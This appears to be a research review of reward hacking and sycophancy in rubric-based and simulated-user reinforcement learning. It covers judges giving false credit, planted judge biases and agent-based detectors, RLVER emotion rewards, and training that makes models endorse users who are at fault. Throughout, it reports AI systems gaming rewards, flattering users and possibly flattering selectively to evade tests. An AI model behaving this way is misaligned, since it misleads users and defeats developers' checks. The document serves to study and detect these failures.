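To find out whether rewards produce the habits that raters like, researchers have to train a model on a known reward and check its replies against a separate measure as it learns. Studies of finished models can't show this. Several teams ran such experiments with rubrics in 2026, mostly on medical and scientific questions. More of the evidence on approval than on rubrics comes from social settings, but little of it tracks a model through training.

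### The share of points a reply earns

A rubric reward is the share of points that a reply earns, but not every rubric item describes something good. Items that describe faults have negative weights, and a reply earns their points by avoiding the fault. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the reward is:

(weight of good items met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

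Every weight counts as positive in this sum, so adding an item worth −1 for flattering the user to the 4-point rubric for the birthday quarrel would raise the total weight to 5. A reply that acknowledges her feelings, calls her a wonderful sister and stops there would earn 1/5, or 0.2, for the acknowledgment. A blank reply would also earn 0.2, because it doesn't flatter her. A candid reply that does everything right would earn 1.

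This reward can go wrong in two ways. The judge may credit an item that the reply doesn't meet, or it may judge every item correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud's team, at the data company Scale AI, designed an experiment to tell these failures apart.

### Training against a weak judge

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. They did two training runs for each subject, one with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini is cheap but agreed with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on only 83% of medical items and 76% of science items. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of items in both subjects. The panel took no part in the training.

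Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the rubric items the model had just started getting credit for and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

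These percentages are higher than the judge's overall error rate, because newly credited items include many on which an erratic judge has simply changed its verdict. The share of errors can also rise just because real improvements run out. But other results suggest that the model did get worse. In medicine, the weak judge's rewards kept rising until the end of training, while the panel's peaked about halfway through and then slipped. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained against the weak judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained against the strong judge kept almost all of its gain.

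Versions of Qwen with two and four times as many parameters showed much the same rise in false credits in medicine, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe and sort 53,447 false credits, which fell into three groups. This table uses invented rubric items and replies to show how each mistake might look in the birthday quarrel.

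| The judge's mistake | Share of false credits | Illustrative rubric item | Illustrative reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement as the whole | 36% | Acknowledges both the user's hurt and her brother's | "It must hurt that he's so cold." |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 35% | Suggests apologising to the brother | "You could ring him tonight." |
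| Accepting something on the same topic | 29% | Asks what she told her brother the next morning | "How do you feel about your brother?" |

Nobody seems to have counted these mistakes for rubrics about social skills. The second kind may be especially hard to avoid in such rubrics, because tactful people often leave things unsaid. A judge that credits only explicit statements would penalise a reply that lets the sister work out for herself that she was at fault, while one that readily infers what a reply leaves out would reward vague replies as well as tactful ones.

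### A better judge and a worse answer

The strong judge avoided most of the false credits, but the answers still got worse in other ways. When the panel members used the rubrics, they preferred the medical model trained against this judge to the same model before training on 86% of questions. When they judged without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78%.

Without the rubrics, the panel rated the trained model's answers 1.1 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale. But it rated them 0.9 points lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness. The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800. Training on science questions did less damage, but judges without the rubric still preferred the trained model on only 38% of questions.

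The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or clear formatting, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer can be wrong, bloated or beside the point. During training, the model went from meeting 28% of the first kind of item to meeting 43%, while its score on the second kind fell from 52% to 50%. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. They did not test whether training on more balanced rubrics would remove the problem.

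The comparison may also exaggerate the decline. When judging without a rubric, the judges were told to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That instruction is reasonable in medicine, but it penalizes the trained model's main weakness, so it probably pushed the judges towards the untrained model. Each combination of subject and judge also had only one training run.

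Rubrics for social skills probably have the same imbalance, because it is harder to write items that penalize being glib, intrusive or exhausting than items that reward validating someone's feelings. A model trained on such a rubric might learn to do everything on the list in every reply, much like the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found. But this is an inference from findings in medicine and science.

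### Hiding rubric items at random

One remedy is to make the rubric less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly ignored some rubric items at each training step. They scored all replies to a question on the same remaining items, so the scores stayed comparable. If a model has learned that a tidy bulleted list satisfies "well organised", then whenever that item is left out, the list earns no reward from it.

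They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the models on separate test questions. Claude gave the largest model these scores, as percentages.

| | No items ignored | About 30% ignored | About 50% ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score during training | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
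| Science, best score during training | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Ignoring some rubric items raised the late scores by up to 7 points in science and up to 3 points in medicine, where the middle-sized model gained the most. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half of the items ignored, the largest model's science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with about 22 points with the full rubric. In medicine, ignoring 60% of the items did slightly more harm than good. Yang and colleagues also tried an existing method that gives extra weight to the items that best distinguish between replies, but it did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

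In medicine, stopping training earlier would have worked at least as well as ignoring half of the items, since the ordinary model's best score (31.2) was higher than the late average with half ignored (30.1). But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's scores keep going up. The developer could use the stronger judge's scores to decide, but that judge costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

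Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and then measure how likely it would be to write those same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises while the model is learning what the rubric requires and levels off or falls when that learning stops. In all four runs, the measure closely followed the panel's rewards (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of when they did.

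The test also showed that the untrained model could meet about 75% of a medical rubric when shown the rubric, which was more than it met at any point in training without seeing it. Much of the training therefore seems to have taught the model to include, without being asked, things it already knew how to write.

Neither method can supply an item that the rubric lacks. Developers may want to keep some items at every step. In a conversation about suicide, for example, ignoring the item on whether the user is safe would let the model skip that question without losing any reward.

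### Finding where the hacking starts

Another approach is to look for reward hacking in the training records. Detectors are hard to test on ordinary training because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted a known bias in the judge. In each run, a reply earned a bonus of 0.5 if it had one chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format.

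Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on health questions and on instruction-following tasks, with each of four biases planted in the reward. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. On health questions, it began adding blessings by about step 68 when the reward favored them, but took until about step 460 to start praising its own answers when the reward favored self-praise. The self-praising model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, while a model trained without a planted bias reached 47.4.

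The model generally exploited a feature sooner if it was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only six cases. If it holds for empathy, a model would quickly start using warmth to get higher scores from its judge, since good supportive replies are often warm. The problem would also be hard to detect, because the developer wants some warmth anyway.

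The detector was an AI agent that could see the questions, replies, scores and rubrics, but not the planted bias. It compared early replies with late ones, looking for a shortcut and the step where it began to spread. The best version found the hacking in all six runs. Its estimate of when the hacking began was within 16 steps in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where the change was gradual. Two simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

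### Rubrics for supportiveness and empathy

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried rubric training with social values in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They deliberately chose 20 values that might lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic replies, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics still rewarded sycophancy. The one for supportiveness penalised replies that "challenge the user's position", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even if the user had the facts wrong.

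The researchers paired each rubric with one that favoured the opposite of the value. They trained Llama 3.2 3B separately on each of the 40 rubrics and tested how often each model agreed with a user when it should have challenged or corrected them. Models trained to show the values did this 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposite. In all 20 pairs, the model trained to show the value agreed more often. The average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points.

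These effects are small, especially since the researchers chose the values to produce them. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so the social rubrics added only about 2 percentage points. Among 20 values chosen at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. So a rubric for empathy doesn't have to teach flattery, and whether it does probably depends largely on whether its wording treats disagreement as unkind.

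This experiment shows that rubric training can increase inappropriate agreement in conversations about personal and moral matters as well as facts. It doesn't show whether the models got better or worse at supporting people. To find out, someone would need to repeat the Scale AI comparison with supportive replies and have people who haven't seen the rubric choose between the trained and untrained models.

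### When users' approval is part of the reward

The best-known case of a model becoming too agreeable involved users' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and people quickly noticed that it flattered them and praised poor ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

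That account is plausible, but several things changed at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) see the episode as part of a wider problem. Users and raters judge a reply right after reading it, but advice about a relationship or a difficult decision may take weeks to prove good or bad. Anderson and colleagues suggest that companies offer a mode in which the user can ask to be challenged and the model has to explain its disagreement.

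Researchers had warned about sycophancy well before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models for human approval on reading questions and programming tasks. The models became better at convincing people with limited time that their answers were right, but the answers were no more accurate.

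However, people don't always prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI judge to grade replies from three large collections of human choices. They calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column covers only messages in which the user made a moral or interpersonal claim that the judge considered invalid.

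| Collection | Who chose | All messages | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. The most important exception for social skills is Chatbot Arena, where people strongly favoured agreement with mistaken moral claims. Its voters rate replies to their own messages, so this result fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is strongest under that condition. The evidence is only suggestive, because the three collections also differ in their messages, models and instructions. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT also comes from the person who wrote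 the message, and even a modest bias in such ratings can grow during training.

### How endorsement affects the user

Cheng and colleagues call it social sycophancy when a model excessively affirms a user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even when it disagrees with what the user says, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you".

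Besides the forum quarrels, the researchers gave the eleven models 3,027 general requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, the models endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, excluding replies that took no clear position. Across all three sets, they affirmed users 49% more often than people did.

Three experiments with people tested how endorsement affects the user. In two of them, a total of 1,605 participants imagined being in one of four quarrels and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. People who received endorsement rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the real ones. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so training on approval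 would reinforce these replies.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the reply's tone separately from its verdict, so that some participants read a friendly, human-like reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did telling them that the reply came from a human instead of an AI.

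In the live chats, the endorsing replies also mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, according to the study's 2025 preprint. This may partly explain why people became less willing to make amends. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not follow up to see whether people mended the quarrel.

If the harm comes from the verdict, a developer could in principle reward a warm tone and penalise unwarranted endorsement. This works only if training for warmth does not change the content of the replies.

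### Warm training and wrong answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a language model rewrite AI replies from real conversations with people in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same. The dataset had 3,667 replies in 1,617 conversations, according to a 2025 preprint of the study. The researchers then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

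The warm models had higher error rates than the originals on all four sets of factual questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, and the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

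The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on one test, so training hadn't simply damaged them. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

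The models learned by copying examples rather than from a reward, and no rater or judge scored their replies. The rewritten replies may also have softened some corrections along with the tone, in which case the models learned the softening directly from the examples. Still, the result suggests that models link a warm style with going along with the user, which is a warning for anyone who rewards warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the link comes from human writing, where people often don't contradict each other because they want to avoid conflict.

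The researchers could count errors because the questions all had factual answers. Nobody can count errors that way in a model's opinion on whether someone's brother is overreacting. Warm training probably shifts this kind of advice too, since it had a larger effect with sad users, but the study didn't test that.

### Penalising agreement without penalising empathy

A penalty on agreement, like the one Shapira and colleagues propose, could also punish empathy if it relies on a crude measure. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of social sycophancy, counts behaviours that protect the user's self-image. Validating the user's feelings, hedging advice and accepting the user's account of the situation each make a single reply score as more sycophantic.

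*FIGS* (2026), a rival test, argues that this counts warmth as sycophancy. To demonstrate the problem, its developers had GPT-5.6-Luna write replies with as little of the three behaviours as possible. The replies passed both tests for sycophancy, but most failed a separate *FIGS* check for whether they validated the user an appropriate amount.

If a developer subtracted *ELEPHANT*'s scores from the reward, training would probably push the model towards replies like "You left him waiting. Apologise." That reply would lose no points because it doesn't validate, hedge or accept the sister's account of the quarrel. It is also right about what she should do, but it ignores that she is upset, and she may stop reading before she gets to the advice.

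## Can the reaction of the person being helped replace the rater?

A reward based on the sister's reaction would drop if she stopped reading. She also knows better than any observer whether a reply made her feel understood. But practising on thousands of real people in distress would be slow and could hurt them, so several teams have used simulated users instead. These teams reward the whole conversation, so a model can get credit for a question that only helps several replies later.

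### How RLVER works

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Tencent that trains a model on the feelings of simulated users.

1. A language model invents a character with a job, hobbies and a way of speaking, and writes a backstory about a problem the character wants to discuss.
2. Each character has one of eight hidden aims, such as hearing that they were not at fault, reflecting on their own conduct or getting useful advice. The backstory specifies which kinds of reply will raise the character's mood and which will lower it.
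3. The model in training replies to the character's message.
4. The simulator, a second language model called DeepSeek-V3, writes down what the reply was trying to express, whether it served the hidden aim and how the character feels about it. It then moves the character's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, up or down by at most 10 points.
5. The simulator writes the character's next message in a mood that fits the new score, without revealing the aim.
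6. The exchange continues until the score reaches the top or bottom of the scale or the conversation reaches its maximum length. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

Suppose the sister starts at 50 and secretly wants to hear that she did nothing wrong. Two soothing replies might add 8 and 7 points, which would give a reward of 0.65 if the conversation ended there. A candid reply might subtract 6 points. If she instead wanted to reflect on her own part in the quarrel, the same candid reply might add 8. The model in training has no access to her aim and has to infer it from what she writes.

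Training on 500 such scenarios raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on the Sentient Benchmark, which scores models by the final emotion of simulated users. GPT-4o scored 79.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated user fully satisfied rose from 2% to 42%. The best trained version had to write out its reasoning before each reply, and a version without this step scored only 61.7.

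These scores are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues used the same simulator and the same eight aims for training and testing. In everyday small talk, again with simulated users, the trained model scored 62.1, below GPT-4o (80.9) and Gemini (83.3). On emotional support, its score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 with stricter characters, who hid their aims better and responded well only to replies that served those aims. The drop shows how much the score depends on how easily the characters are pleased. The ordinary ones often responded well to general encouragement even when it missed their aim. But the drop doesn't prove that the model had merely learned what the simulator rewarded, because any model would probably score lower with stricter characters.

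Training with the stricter characters worked worse. The resulting model scored 66.4 with ordinary characters and 44.7 with strict ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that strict characters give a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from. If so, developers have a practical reason to train on users who are easy to please.

The researchers also tracked which strategies the model used. Praise and "deep empathy" became much more common while advice stayed rare, which they interpret as the model learning genuine empathy. They add that longer replies alone don't explain the higher scores. However, their "deep empathy" category includes self-disclosure that agrees with the user's view, and 57 of the 500 characters wanted praise for what they had done. A model that had only learned to please these characters would probably have changed similarly.

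### What "verifiable" means here

RLVER stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". In mathematics, a verifiable reward is one that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that social predictions have no comparable check, because the same behaviour often has several plausible meanings. For example, "nice job" can be praise or sarcasm.

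Wang and colleagues use the word in a weaker sense. The simulator follows fixed steps to derive each change in emotion from the character, the conversation and the aim, and outputs the reasoning for each one. A developer can use this reasoning to check whether the character's reaction fits the backstory, but not whether a real person in the sister's position would have felt better.

So this kind of verification concerns reliability more than validity, and even reliability is uncertain when a language model produces the score. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) report that an AI judge may give different scores to nearly identical conversations. When the judge's scores for several possible replies hardly differ, their training method ignores those scores and rewards the replies for following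 a planned strategy. They studied scores for achieving a goal, but there is no obvious reason why emotion scores would not have the same problem.

RLVER cites earlier work as evidence that the emotion score is valid. In that work, the score correlated strongly with a standard questionnaire about helping relationships and with ratings of empathy. But a model trained on the score could learn to raise it without becoming more empathetic, so the comparison would have to be repeated on trained models, preferably with real people reporting their own feelings.

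The simulated user's backstory lists in advance what will please the character, so it still works like a rubric, written for one person and hidden from the model. Choosing the eight aims and how many characters have each is therefore part of writing that rubric.

Another approach bases the reward on evidence in the conversation itself. Ong and colleagues have a language model compare two interpretations of someone's behaviour and look for observable signs that favour one over the other, such as a tone that contradicts the words "Nice job". Their method beat seven others on four benchmarks, including one on sentiment and one on intentions. But the method trains a model to interpret people, and a model that interprets the sister correctly still has to decide what to tell her.

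### Which remark earned the reward?

A single score at the end of a conversation also gives little information about which remark helped. Several teams have worked on this problem in Sotopia, an environment where two language models play characters with private goals, such as selling furniture with a missing handle. An AI judge, usually GPT-4o, scores each character from 0 to 10 on how far they achieved their goal. This rewards a model for achieving its own character's goal rather than for helping its partner, and a misleading claim can sometimes win a negotiation.

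In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and give every remark a credit between 0 and 1, then multiplied that credit by the conversation's overall score. A remark with a credit of 0.25 gets 2 points if the conversation scored 8 and 1 point if it scored 4. They did this separately for achieving the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge, rescaled each result to between 0 and 1, and averaged the three. A friendly remark with rescaled results of 0.2 for the goal, 1.0 for the relationship and 0.6 for knowledge therefore gets 0.6, even though it barely advances the goal. They then trained a reward model to predict each remark's value from the conversation up to that point.

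The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.17 on 14 hard scenarios, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also the judge and had assigned the credit used in training, so Yu and colleagues had people score some conversations too, in a test with a different partner model.

| Training method | GPT-4o's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and self-training | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Credit for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
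| Credit for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

People also rated the full method above imitation, but their scores rose by 0.48 points, while GPT-4o's rose by 0.97. Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.60 points and people's by 0.09. Yu and colleagues conclude that the improvement did not come from reward hacking, partly because it also appeared with four other AI judges and several partners. They are probably right that the model improved, but much of the extra gain seems to come from something that raises GPT-4o's scores and that people hardly notice.

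GPT-4o's scores also correlated best with people's (0.87) for the model it overrated most. As with the AI judges of essays, a high correlation did not guarantee that the scores were at the right level.

*SAVOIR* (2026) assigns credit differently, based on what each remark makes possible later. It removes some of the remarks from a conversation, simulates how the conversation might continue, and scores the results. It then divides the credit among the remarks using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what a player adds over every order in which the players could join.

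Suppose the sister sends her brother an apology and an offer to cook dinner. The simulated continuations score 5 on average with neither message, 6 with only the apology, 7 with only the offer and 9 with both. The apology adds 1 point if it is counted first and 2 if it is counted after the offer, so its credit is the average, 1.5. The offer adds 2 points if it is counted first and 3 if it is counted after the apology, so its credit is 2.5. The two credits add up to the full 4-point improvement.

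The resulting model scored 7.18 on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as partner and judge, compared with 6.68 for the developers' re-run of Sotopia-RL. Yu and colleagues reported 7.17 for the original, so nearly all of the advantage depends on using the re-run as the baseline. Five human experts rated the new model's replies as more strategic, at 4.06 out of 5 compared with 3.41, but a strategic reply can serve the speaker better than the listener. The model also did worse with more capable partners, scoring 17.8% lower with Gemini 3 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

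*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on whole conversations, so an early remark can earn credit for a success many turns later. After each remark, an AI judge writes two to four yes-or-no rubric items for each of six qualities, including progress towards the goal and attention to the relationship. Rapport gets more weight early in the conversation and the goal gets more in the middle, while the weights at the end balance closing the matter with keeping the relationship. In one example, a character wants a friend to play a board game faster. The untrained model waits for the friend to suggest a time limit, while the trained model proposes a timer and holds him to ninety seconds.

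Across four benchmarks and four small models, this training raised the rate of achieving goals by an average of 9.2 percentage points. On the main benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B achieved its goal 42.3% of the time before training, 48.6% with Sotopia-RL and 52.3% with the new method. Sotopia-RL lowered the relationship score from 31 to 26, on a scale from −100 to 100, while the new method raised it to 36. Language models judged all these results. In a check on 100 conversations, their scores correlated with people's at 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships, but the check did not test whether people would see gains of the same size.

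Assigning credit more precisely helps a model find the remarks that raise its reward, but it doesn't make the reward a better measure of help. If the sister's mood improves when the model blames her brother, more precise credit will only help the model learn faster which sentence improved it.

### Users who want to hear that they are right

Of RLVER's 500 characters, 66 wanted the model to agree that they were not at fault, and 57 wanted praise for what they had done. Together they make up 24.6% of the characters, the same share that *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counts as seeking validation. The model can earn reward from these characters either by identifying them and endorsing only them, or by endorsing everyone more readily.

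To find out which happens, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVER's method and varied only the share of validation-seekers. They trained three models at each share of 0%, 24.6% and 50%, and one at 12%. They then gave each trained model 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. The community had found half of the posters at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

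Two AI judges from different companies labelled the replies. On 132 replies where two human annotators agreed, the judges gave the same label as the humans 97% and 96% of the time. Of 52 replies that were warm but named the poster's fault, each judge wrongly labelled only 7 as endorsements.

The untrained model endorsed 34% of the people at fault. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, at 34 to 36%. For every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers added in training, the rate rose by 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other. Training with RLVER's usual mix already raised it.

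Asking the model for honesty hardly helped. The researchers added a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly" to the same posts. Averaged over the six runs with shares of 24.6% or 50%, endorsement of people at fault rose by 11.1 points with the request and 12.7 points without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even in the untrained model, the request lowered endorsement by only 1 to 4 points.

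### Worse discrimination or a lower threshold?

A model might endorse more people who are at fault because it has become worse at telling who is at fault, or because it has become more likely to endorse anyone, whether or not they are at fault. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, distinguishes between these explanations.

We can picture the model giving each poster a hidden score for how innocent they seem and endorsing everyone above a cut-off. In this picture, the scores of people who are at fault form a bell curve, and the scores of people who are not form another of the same width, further to the right. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations. The endorsement threshold (c) is how far the cut-off lies to the right of the midpoint between the centres. The lower the threshold,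 the more readily the model endorses people.

The untrained model endorsed 61% of the people not at fault and 34% of those at fault. The function z converts each percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.61) is 0.28 because 61% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 0.28.

d′ = z(0.61) − z(0.34) = 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69

c = −(z(0.61) + z(0.34)) / 2 = −(0.28 − 0.41) / 2 = 0.07

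Zhang and colleagues estimate from one judge's labels that raising the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50% lowered the threshold by 0.46 and raised discrimination slightly, by 0.12. Using the other judge's labels, they estimate a larger fall in the threshold (0.69) and no clear change in discrimination. This table shows the estimates from the first judge's labels applied to the untrained model, compared with what would happen if the model lost all ability to discriminate.

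| | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) | Endorses people not at fault | Endorses people at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.69 | 0.07 | 61% | 34% |
| Estimated effect of 50% validation-seekers | 0.81 | −0.39 | 79% | 50% |
| If discrimination vanished and the threshold stayed the same | 0 | 0.07 | 47% | 47% |

A model will endorse more people who are at fault if it can no longer tell who is at fault, or if its threshold for endorsing anyone falls. In the first case, it will also endorse fewer people who are not at fault, while in the second it will endorse more of them. In the experiment, the model endorsed more people in both groups and could still tell the groups apart about as well as before.

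The model did not distinguish people at fault from people not at fault very well. With a d′ of 0.69, if it were given one person of each kind, it would score the person not at fault as more innocent about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its apparent mistakes may also be reasonable disagreements with the Reddit vote.

Overall accuracy would barely reflect the change. If endorsing people not at fault and withholding endorsement from the others both count as correct, the untrained model is right 63.5% of the time and the model in the second row about 65%. The model in the second row makes fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. Whether that is worse overall depends on how much harm each error does. Failing to endorse an innocent person may simply mean taking no position, but wrongly telling the sister she isn't at fault may leave her waiting for an apology she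 owes her brother.

The trained model is more lenient: it approves more of both the weak cases and the strong ones, but still ranks them in roughly the same order. This leniency would cancel out in a comparison between replies, but here each person gets a separate verdict. If the model gave scores, raising the threshold for approval could correct for the leniency, but a chatbot's reply doesn't include a score.

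### Why the model stopped challenging people

Zhang and colleagues checked several other explanations. Models trained with more validation-seekers also moved further from the original model, but no model trained without such users shifted by more than 3 points, however far it had moved. Rewording the requests gave similar results.

In some runs, an AI judge's rating of the whole conversation replaced the emotion score as the reward, but this didn't remove the effect either. The judge wasn't shown the user's aim or emotion score, and its rubric didn't mention agreement. Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50% still increased endorsement of people who were at fault and had asked for honesty by 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 with the emotion score. The judge could see the simulated users' messages, and its ratings correlated with their emotion scores at 0.76. A neutral rubric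 may therefore do little to prevent the effect if the judge can see that the user ended the conversation happy.

The reward should have favored challenging users who wanted to reflect on their own conduct, but during training, the model's endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%. The algorithm compares only four conversations with the same user at a time. If the model endorses the user in all four, the comparison can't reveal that a challenge would have earned more. The users' opening messages also gave little indication of what they wanted, so the model behaved much as hidden-context theory predicts for a learner that can't tell its raters apart.

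The result changed when the researchers told the model each user's aim during training. The model then endorsed at least 96% of users who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. Among users with other aims, it endorsed those at fault less often than the untrained model did. This protects users who want candour, but only because the model gives both groups what they asked for. Its endorsements didn't match who was at fault any better than before.

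A more capable model might infer a person's aim without being told. It could stay candid with people who want candour and flatter the rest. This selective flattery would be harder to detect by testing the model on posts that state no aim. Nobody seems to have tested whether larger models do this under RLVER's method.

### Why the usual tests missed it

The same trained models looked almost unchanged on three standard benchmarks, so a developer who relied on these tests would have had no reason to suspect a problem. *ELEPHANT*'s validation score changed little (−8.4 to +1.8 points) because it counts most warm replies as validating even when they also name the poster's fault. On SycophancyEval, which tests whether a model changes factual answers to suit the user, the Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the original. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, the untrained model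 scored 50 and the trained ones scored between 48 and 58, but these scores were unrelated to the share of validation-seekers.

*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) also audits RLVER, testing how robust agents trained with it are against adversarial users. According to Zhang and colleagues, the audit covers manipulation through validation but not whether the agents endorse people who are at fault.

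A test can detect a change in the threshold only if it includes both people who are at fault and people who are not, and reports the two groups separately. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to AI agents whose users dispute an answer. They ask whether agents give way more readily to valid corrections than to manipulation, and judge a remedy by how it affects the agents' ability to tell the two apart. This standard is sensible because an agent that just gave way less often would also reject more valid corrections.

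Zhang and colleagues also tested six models that other developers had released after similar training. According to both judges, five of the six endorsed a larger share of the people at fault who had asked for honesty than their original models did. The increase was only 3 to 6 percentage points for one RLVER model, while Kardia-R1 rose from 30% to 64%. The researchers had predicted an increase in two particular models but clearly found it in only one. The released models also differed from their originals in data, rewards and algorithms, so this comparison can't show that the mix of users caused the increase.

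### How far the finding reaches

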